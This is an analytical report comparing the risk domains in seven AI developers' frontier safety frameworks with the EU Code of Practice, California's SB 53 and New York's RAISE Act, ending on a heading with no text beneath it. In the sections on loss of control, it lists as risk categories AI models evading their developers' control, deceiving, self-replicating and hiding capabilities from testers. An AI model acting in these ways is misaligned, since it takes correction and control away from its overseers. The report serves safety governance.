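# Risk domains in AI developers' safety frameworks compared with those named in law

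## Safety frameworks and the laws that name the risks they must address

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out the severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI laboratories promised governments, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, that they would publish such policies. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and keeps an archive of these policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

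Each framework covers a set of risk domains, meaning categories of severe harm such as cyberattack or biological weapons. At first every company chose its own domains, but public authorities later wrote lists too. The European Union published its list in July 2025, in the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the EU Code"). California followed with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York with the RAISE Act. The developers' lists and the legal lists overlap a good deal but do not match. The seven developers compared here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

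### How a capability threshold works

Developers write their rules around a model's abilities because they can roughly measure these before release, while nobody can measure in advance how much harm the model will do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a decision about release when a model reaches it.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, for example, sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model meets the threshold if it could coach a person without subject expertise to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, and if it adds materially to what an internet search or other public tools already offer. Amazon first tests the limits of the model's ability with automated benchmarks, probing by outside specialists, and uplift studies, which are controlled trials comparing people who have the model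 with people who don't. If the model meets the threshold, Amazon adds safeguards, tests it again with them in place, and does not release it to the public until the safeguards are adequate.

Other developers set several thresholds in one domain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at Critical also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. No OpenAI model was designated Critical until September 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company judged that its Astra model met the threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

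Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft first tests a model on benchmarks of general ability, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. Only a model that shows frontier-level ability goes on to a deeper assessment, which rates it low, medium, high or critical in each domain. A model rated high or critical gets more review and more safeguards, then a second rating. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot bring the model down to medium or below.

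Almost all of these thresholds are qualitative, and terms such as "meaningful uplift" and "reliably" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the test results. Microsoft argues that the science of evaluation is young and that qualitative thresholds remain useful across different models. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before, but finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. Microsoft's argument seems fair, but two companies can write nearly the same qualitative threshold and apply it quite differently.

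### The seven frameworks

These texts change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026. The latest, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

Microsoft replaced its February 2025 framework a year later, adding two risk domains. The first, harmful manipulation, is the use of a model to distort what large groups or important decision-makers believe or do. The second, loss of control, occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In its change log, Microsoft attributes the revision to the completion of the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is unusually direct evidence that the legal lists of risks led a developer to change its own.

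OpenAI instead added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. (Microsoft's main policy has the same title.) OpenAI wrote it as a compliance framework, to meet legal duties, and keeps it separate from its older, voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so that is the document to compare with other developers' policies. It may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version.

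Amazon appears not to have replaced its February 2025 framework, although it committed in that document to revisit it at least once a year. Meta and xAI have both replaced the 2025 frameworks that the Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed in November 2025.

| Developer | Framework | Version and date | Declared risk domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage by AI systems; automated research and development (domains as set in version 3.0) |
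| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3, September 2025; updated by July 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 2025 text; fuller version by July 2026 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological; loss of control from 2026 |
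| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025; fuller version by July 2026 | Malicious use, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack; loss of control |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research and development |

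Five of the seven developers track the automation of AI research in some form, Microsoft under autonomy and OpenAI under self-improvement. The worry, as Amazon puts it, is that a model able to replace human researchers could speed up the arrival of other dangerous models. None of the legal lists includes this as a separate item, and the laws either treat it as a cause of other risks or do not mention it. Conversely, some developers left out risks that the laws name.

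### What the laws list

The EU Code details the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. Signatories must identify such risks in two ways, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition of the full text. They must conduct their own search across broad types of risk, from public health to society as a whole, and they must always assess the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

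The signatory then defines risk tiers, which it uses to decide whether each risk is acceptable. A tier normally describes a capability, so it serves much the same purpose as a capability threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the tiers must be measurable and include at least one not yet reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed capabilities or users get around its safeguards.

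California's SB 53 relies on a single definition, that of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's creation, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things on a short list, which defines the risk domains.

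| Domain | EU Code, Appendix 1.4 | SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or raising the impact they could achieve | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattack | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | A cyberattack by the model with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
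| Other serious crime by a model | No separate item | Conduct with no meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting | No item |

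The European and Californian entries on cyberattack differ in scope. The European wording covers help to attackers, such as a criminal gang that uses a model to find vulnerabilities, write the code that exploits them and attack more targets at once. The Californian wording covers a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, it could exclude an attack that a skilled person directs closely from start to finish, even if the model did most of the work. Developers' own thresholds mostly resemble the European version. Amazon's, for example, concerns a moderately skilled attacker who uses a model to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

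The EU Code is again more detailed than SB 53 on loss of control, where SB 53 names only the evasion of control. The Code lists possible sources of the risk: misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models. Automated AI research falls under the last item, which also appears in the Code's separate appendix of risk sources, among the capabilities that signatories should take into account.

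Most frameworks have no obvious category for the part of the Californian definition that covers serious crime. OpenAI's compliance framework includes it under loss of control, which the company defines as an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, wording close to the European phrasing. The category also covers evasion of a developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. OpenAI has in effect put two parts of the Californian definition into one European category. That is a sensible drafting choice, but a reader who looks for an entry called "serious crime" in a developer's framework may conclude too quickly that the developer has ignored it.

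SB 53's definition also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information a model gives out, if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks take an approach similar to the first exclusion, since both measure a model's help against what is already available.

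EU and US rules clearly differ on manipulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026. It finds that every US bill it examined covers CBRN, cyberattack and serious crime with minimal human control, and that most also cover loss of control. Only the EU also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. The closest risk in SB 53 is theft, including theft by false pretences. A model that, on its own initiative, conned people out of more than a billion dollars in a single incident could therefore count, but one that changed the result of a national election through false personal messages would not, unless it also caused another harm on the law's list.

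### New York, other states and federal law

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amending law in 2026 rewrote much of it to follow SB 53. The amended act uses SB 53's concept of catastrophic risk, which covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of control. Like SB 53, it does not name manipulation. The two state laws can therefore mostly be treated together when comparing risk domains.

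The New York and California laws differ in other duties. CSIS notes that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California sets deadlines according to severity. The New York act has no protection for whistleblowers. Both laws require developers only to disclose whether they used a third party for testing.

Illinois's S.B. 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved as of June 2026, has a structure like that of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. CSIS reports that it goes further by making third-party evaluation a firm obligation. Similar bills in Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts (S. 2630) were at earlier stages.

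By the end of June 2026, no federal statute had displaced any of these laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws it considers cumbersome. However, an executive order does not repeal a state statute, and the recommendation is not binding. The June 2026 federal scheme for giving the government access to models before release is voluntary and does not change the duty to publish a framework. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a guide for businesses dated 9 July, treats the Californian duties as in effect.

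### Who is bound, and from when

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is separate from the Code of Practice, requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can designate other models.

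The EU Code is voluntary and gives providers a way to show that they meet Article 55. Its four specified systemic risks are binding only because companies that sign the chapter take on a duty to assess all four. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright, but it has accepted the same four risks as the others.

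Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55. A provider that has not signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that a provider could do this by comparing its own measures with those in the Code and explaining the gaps. The Commission also warns that such providers may receive more requests for information.

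The effect on individual domains is less clear. Meta has no fixed list to work through, so it does not have to use harmful manipulation as a heading. It still has to assess the systemic risks of its models, and the Act's definition of systemic risk extends to public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This definition is broad enough that Meta would need to justify leaving manipulation out altogether, and it is unclear whether the Commission would accept a justification.

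Under the Code, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. It only has to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary. The public policy, which is all an outside reader can check, may therefore cover fewer domains than the copy given to the AI Office. Amazon's public framework includes neither loss of control nor harmful manipulation among its domains, but this does not by itself show that Amazon has broken its commitment.

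SB 53 applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Those with annual gross revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers", and only they must write and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. Companies the size of Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the revenue test, so whether they are covered depends on the computing power used to train their own models. Microsoft has avoided some of the uncertainty by applying its first-stage screening to any of its models that falls within the scope of the EU Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

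Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on those assessments. The framework must also address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. The statute lets the developer set each threshold.

The European duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules, for example by demanding information or ordering a recall, until 2 August 2026, a year after they first applied. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers do not yet have to follow its list of risks, though they have begun to write it into their frameworks.

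## What counts as covering a risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not address manipulation at all, according to Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, July 2025). A few months later, the Future of Life Institute found a passage on the subject in the same version of the policy. Anthropic had consulted experts about highly persuasive models and concluded that people did not yet understand the ability well enough for the policy to include commitments on it.

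Both descriptions are fair, because Papadatos was looking for rules and the Future of Life Institute was looking for any mention of a risk. People who say a framework "covers" a risk can mean either, or something in between.

### Four levels of coverage

A four-level scale distinguishes these meanings. It applies to each domain separately because a developer may have detailed rules on biological weapons but only one sentence on loss of control. The table illustrates each level with an invented entry on cyberattack.

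| Level | Invented framework entry | What the developer has promised about cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | "We assess whether our models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons." | Nothing |
| Named | "We also follow our models' offensive cyber abilities and will report on them as methods improve." | To pay attention |
| Threshold set | "A model reaches our cyber threshold if it can break into a fully patched company network without human help." | To recognise a dangerous level of ability |
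| Threshold tied to safeguards and release decisions | "We will offer a model above the cyber threshold only to vetted customers, and only after its safeguards have withstood two weeks of attack by outside testers. Otherwise we will withhold it." | To do particular things at that level |

If a framework mentions a domain only to explain why the developer left it out, the domain counts as absent, the lowest level. Anthropic's 2025 passage on persuasion therefore leaves manipulation at that level, although giving a reason is better than saying nothing. A domain that the developer studies without defining a danger level counts as named. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists such domains as Research Categories, including long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks. The manipulation entry in OpenAI's 2026 compliance framework, which has no tiers, also counts as named.

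Few developers define a threshold without attaching a consequence to it, but xAI did so in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's framework required its models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to show a dishonesty rate below one half on a benchmark called MASK. xAI linked neither number to particular safeguards. Both tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology would pass the first test if it refused nearly all the questions.

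Entries at the top level vary a good deal too. Meta's 2025 framework set clear release rules for three levels of risk. Meta would release a model with moderate risk, withhold one with high risk and stop developing one with critical risk. It also set security requirements by level, such as limiting access to a critical model to a small number of experts. But it required safeguards against misuse only to reduce risk to moderate levels, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it did not define that phrase. The paper also warns that a developer can set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release. The scale records what a developer has committed to do, so a poorly designed commitment can still be at the top level.

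### What the EU Code requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of the EU Code, lists the duties as numbered Measures. After a signatory identifies its risks under Measure 2.1, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop scenarios describing how the harm from each risk could come about.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), considered the duty to write scenarios one of the Code's most important changes. Until then, Meta had been almost alone in publishing the scenarios it worried about. Other companies referred vaguely to biological or cyber threats, so outsiders did not know which attack a developer had in mind and found it hard to criticise its thresholds.

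Measures 3.1 to 3.5 deal with analysis. The signatory gathers outside information, such as incident records and forecasts, and tests the model, partly with open-ended tests that may reveal unexpected abilities. It also models how the risk could lead to harm, estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, and keeps monitoring the model after release. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

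Measure 4.1 matters most for coverage because it requires measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one tier the model has not reached. A signatory may use other criteria for a risk it found through its own search if tiers do not suit that risk. This exception does not cover the four specified risks, so a signatory must define measurable tiers for manipulation even if it finds manipulation hard to measure.

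The rule about a tier not yet reached prevents developers from running out of thresholds. If a developer has defined only one cyber tier and its new model reaches it, the developer can add the safeguards it promised, but its framework has no further threshold for a still more capable model. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define a higher tier. Under Measure 1.1, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

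In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the top cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. The Code does not govern that voluntary framework, but if OpenAI used the framework's two cyber levels as its cyber tiers under the Code, it would now need a third.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the process from risk identification onwards.

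Campos thought this rule would stop Anthropic from using interim safeguards, as its policy then allowed, instead of stopping when the required ones were not ready. He may be right, but the text of Measure 4.2 can be read differently. Nothing in it prevents a company from going ahead if the company judges that its interim safeguards make the risk acceptable.

The Code thus requires the top level of the scale for all four specified risks. Measure 1.1 also requires the framework to outline the safeguards needed at each tier. But the Code does not set the tiers themselves or the acceptable amount of risk. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He accepts that regulators would currently struggle to write such figures for every AI risk. Signatories must justify their tiers, but two companies could still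 comply with quite different tolerances for the same danger.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 on frameworks, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must describe. Paragraphs (a)(2) and (a)(3) cover thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them. Paragraph (a)(4) covers how the developer reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

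The company chooses its own thresholds and may define several tiers. The section does not require measurable thresholds, a threshold that the current model has not yet reached, or a separate threshold for each kind of catastrophic risk.

California also has no equivalent of Measure 4.2. A developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but this section of the law does not forbid deployment if the review goes badly. However, the developer must comply with its own framework, which may forbid it. A company that voluntarily promises in its Californian framework to withhold a model above some threshold is therefore legally bound to do so. That makes the promise more valuable, but it may also discourage companies from making one.

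SB 53 requires a developer to address every part of the scale's top level but doesn't specify what any part must contain. A framework with one loosely worded threshold for all catastrophic risks might comply, but one that merely named CBRN weapons and cyberattack probably would not, because the developer would have no thresholds to describe. The amended RAISE Act appears to set the same standard.

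### METR's example of full coverage

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a framework for an imaginary developer that wants to satisfy both the European and Californian rules. A key marks the origin of each passage. Some passages come from the Code's list of required contents or from the AI Act, some from the Code's broader requirement to describe how a developer assesses and mitigates risk, and some from SB 53. The rest contain example methods and good practice that don't come directly from any of these.

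European material provides most of the structure. The imaginary developer always assesses the four specified risks, looks for others, defines tiers for each one and proceeds only when it judges the risk acceptable. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of these processes, which METR interprets as an account of how the developer will meet Commitments 2 to 6, which range from identifying risks to securing the model against theft. A company could read the phrase more narrowly and publish less. The November 2025 version adds two things to the August version: SB 53 as a source, and a section on reports about the risks of internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of these risks to a Californian state agency.

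METR's sample entry on cyber offence, in the August version, shows how much detail the top level can involve. A model reaches the tier if it could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself at no greater cost than hiring human experts. To test this, METR uses offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, which the model must solve with 50% reliability. Before developing such a model, the company must have security good enough to prevent most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber abilities.

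The example also specifies when testing happens. The developer runs lighter tests each time a model's effective compute (a measure of how much training it has had) doubles, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools. It runs a full assessment before release and, for its most capable model on the market, repeats it at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

METR's example shows which parts a complete entry contains, but each developer still has to find the right numbers. METR does not consider the example state of the art or believe that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level, and it warns that the sample safeguards may be too weak for their tiers.

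### How outside assessors have judged the frameworks

In an article published two days after the final Code appeared, Papadatos judged that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four risks the Code specifies. He criticised the lack of rules on manipulation and the incomplete treatment of cyber offence in Anthropic's policy, and he noted that Meta's framework omitted loss of control. In August, Campos complained that companies were cherry-picking which risks to cover. He thought Google DeepMind might be an exception, but suspected that it had also left out one of the risks.

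In September 2025, version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Stelling and colleagues identify Google DeepMind as the only one of twelve companies whose framework covers all four domains on their list. That list differs slightly from the Code's, with automated machine-learning research as its fourth item instead of loss of control in general. Google DeepMind had separate thresholds for misaligned models, but it called them exploratory and set no criteria for accepting the risk. The Future of Life Institute describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory too. So by late 2025 Google DeepMind had named all four of the Code's risks, but it had not clearly reached the top level in each.

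The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) and its companion sheets compare the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the matching Measures of the Code. They also include three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for which the institute found no published framework. The sheets describe the frameworks without scoring them.

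On Measure 4.1, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds but explained little about how they had set them. It also found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and specific test results. A company that documents such links only internally may satisfy the Code's requirement of measurable tiers, but outside readers can't tell whether it does.

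Stelling and colleagues, all of whom worked at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention what the criterion covers, 50% that it deals with it moderately well, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

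Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table shows the criteria that correspond most closely to the levels of the coverage scale.

| Developer | Overall score | Covers the main known risks | Justifies omissions | Defines thresholds in words | Commits to halt if safeguards fall short |
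|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The number of domains a framework covers is a poor guide to how firm its commitments are. Google DeepMind had the broadest list of domains but the weakest commitment to halt, while Meta covered few domains but had comparatively firm rules for them. Ranking the two companies by number of domains would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by the consequences their frameworks set out.

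The scores for known risks also don't show which risk is missing. OpenAI ties with Google DeepMind at 75%, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no category for manipulation. Companies also earn credit under this criterion for breaking loss of control into parts. OpenAI did this in more detail than any other company, with separate entries for abilities such as self-replication and hiding capabilities from testers. That seems a reasonable way to reward careful thinking about risk, but the scores can't show whether a framework matches the list of risks in a law.

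A revision can also add a risk while making existing thresholds vaguer, as version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework did with some of its thresholds when it added manipulation. Version 2 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, whereas version 3 refers only to historical rates. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes. SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days.

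There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the percentages. The study scores only what a framework contains, so a company with strong internal practices but a thin public document gets a low score. Rankings also depend on method. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of broader safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead. The critics are also less independent of one another than they appear. Papadatos and Campos both co-authored the study, and its criteria come from a risk management framework they had proposed earlier. The study discloses that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

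Many of the scores are for policies that have since been replaced. Both the Future of Life Institute and Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, so Anthropic's 50% score for halting may now be too high. Microsoft's score for known risks is probably now too low, because its February 2026 framework added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Of the seven developers, only OpenAI and apparently Amazon still use the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored.

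## OpenAI's removal of persuasion in 2025 and its partial return in 2026

Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that it judged too persuasive. It removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026, it added the subject to its compliance framework under the European term "harmful manipulation".

### Persuasion as a tracked risk

The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through model output, whether fixed text or a live conversation. OpenAI graded this risk by the kind of human persuasion a model could match. Strong persuasion, such as a campaigner's one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it takes a lot of work. A model that matched it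 could produce unlimited amounts of equally persuasive content at almost no cost.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
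| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI rated models before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if that rating was High or lower. Persuasion was therefore at the top level of the coverage scale, with the same release rule as biological weapons. But OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and the framework contains no definition of a "country-wide change agent" or any way to recognise one in a test.

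In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories, according to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). Persuasion was therefore the category in which GPT-4o came closest to the limit for release. OpenAI had measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations shifted people's political opinions, compared with professionally written articles. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writers in three of twelve comparisons, which put its text just inside Medium. Its voice mode was rated Low. OpenAI later rated its reasoning model o1 Medium for persuasion as well.

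### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025, replacing the four levels with two, High and Critical. The new version sorted capabilities into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, and Research Categories, which do not, and put persuasion in neither. Goldman and Kahn (2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*) reported in Fortune that the company would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people.

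OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion. It believed that many problems with AI persuasion needed solutions at the level of systems or society. It also said that the framework covered only risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". By OpenAI's definition, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

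A capability can become a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say which of these five criteria persuasion failed.

### Applying the five criteria

The **plausible** criterion requires an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm. Persuasion probably meets it, more clearly at the Critical level than at High. OpenAI described the start of such a path in 2023, when it wrote that a model at Critical could be used to control states and extract secrets. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests could persuade a laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen. The path from High is longer, because swinging an election kills nobody directly and the harm depends on what the winner does.

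**Measurable.** OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. It had already measured persuasion in GPT-4o, so some measurement is possible. But a survey taken after someone reads an article records a change in stated opinion, which is far from showing that a model could sway a whole country. Testing for the Critical level would be harder still, since researchers would have to try to talk people into things that were bad for them. Persuasion arguably meets this criterion at the lower levels but not at the levels that matter for severe harm.

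OpenAI's explanation points most directly to the "severe" criterion, because it refers to the definition of severe harm. That definition covers only mass casualties and enormous economic losses, so a stolen election does not meet it unless it leads to one of these, however seriously it damages democracy. However, the criterion requires only a plausible scenario with severe harm, and incitement to mass violence or a deliberately spread financial panic might provide one.

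To count as **net new**, an outcome must be one that the same kind of actor could not achieve at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Persuasion seems to meet this criterion quite easily because scale and cost count, even though propaganda is much older than AI and governments have long been able to reach whole populations. OpenAI argued in 2023 that a model would give almost anyone, nearly free, the kind of persuasion that used to require a large skilled staff.

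The harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it at once or there is no feasible way to remedy it. Persuasion usually works slowly, and people can change their minds again or vote differently next time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the effect, which would make the harm irreversible in practice.

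Mowshowitz thinks this last criterion is the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out. That seems too narrow, since OpenAI's explanation also refers to severity. He traces the criterion to Meta, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly inspired the five criteria. He also accepts that it is sensible to let a company leave out harms that people could deal with after they begin.

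A strict reader of OpenAI's criteria could therefore exclude persuasion for lack of severity or good measurements, but OpenAI applied them less strictly to AI self-improvement. It made self-improvement a Tracked Category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could cause severe harm that is hard to predict. That harm is also indirect, and OpenAI called it only "potentially irremediable". Self-improvement is easier to measure, since OpenAI can compare how long each generation of models takes to develop, but it is hard to see why an indirect path to harm should rule out persuasion and not self-improvement.

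The five criteria also fail to explain why persuasion did not become a Research Category, since those categories exist for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Nuclear and radiological risks are included, even though OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models (accounts of how harm could happen), work on rigorous tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It made none of these promises for persuasion. Its remaining argument, that society must solve much of the problem, supports involving other people in the response but gives little reason to stop measuring the capability.

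Parts of the old persuasion category survived under other names. In 2023, OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as persuasion tests. In version 2, the Research Category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where an autonomous attack requires it, and the category for undermining safeguards includes deception. OpenAI entirely dropped the part about changing the beliefs of large numbers of people, which is the part closest to the EU Code's harmful manipulation.

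### What OpenAI relied on instead

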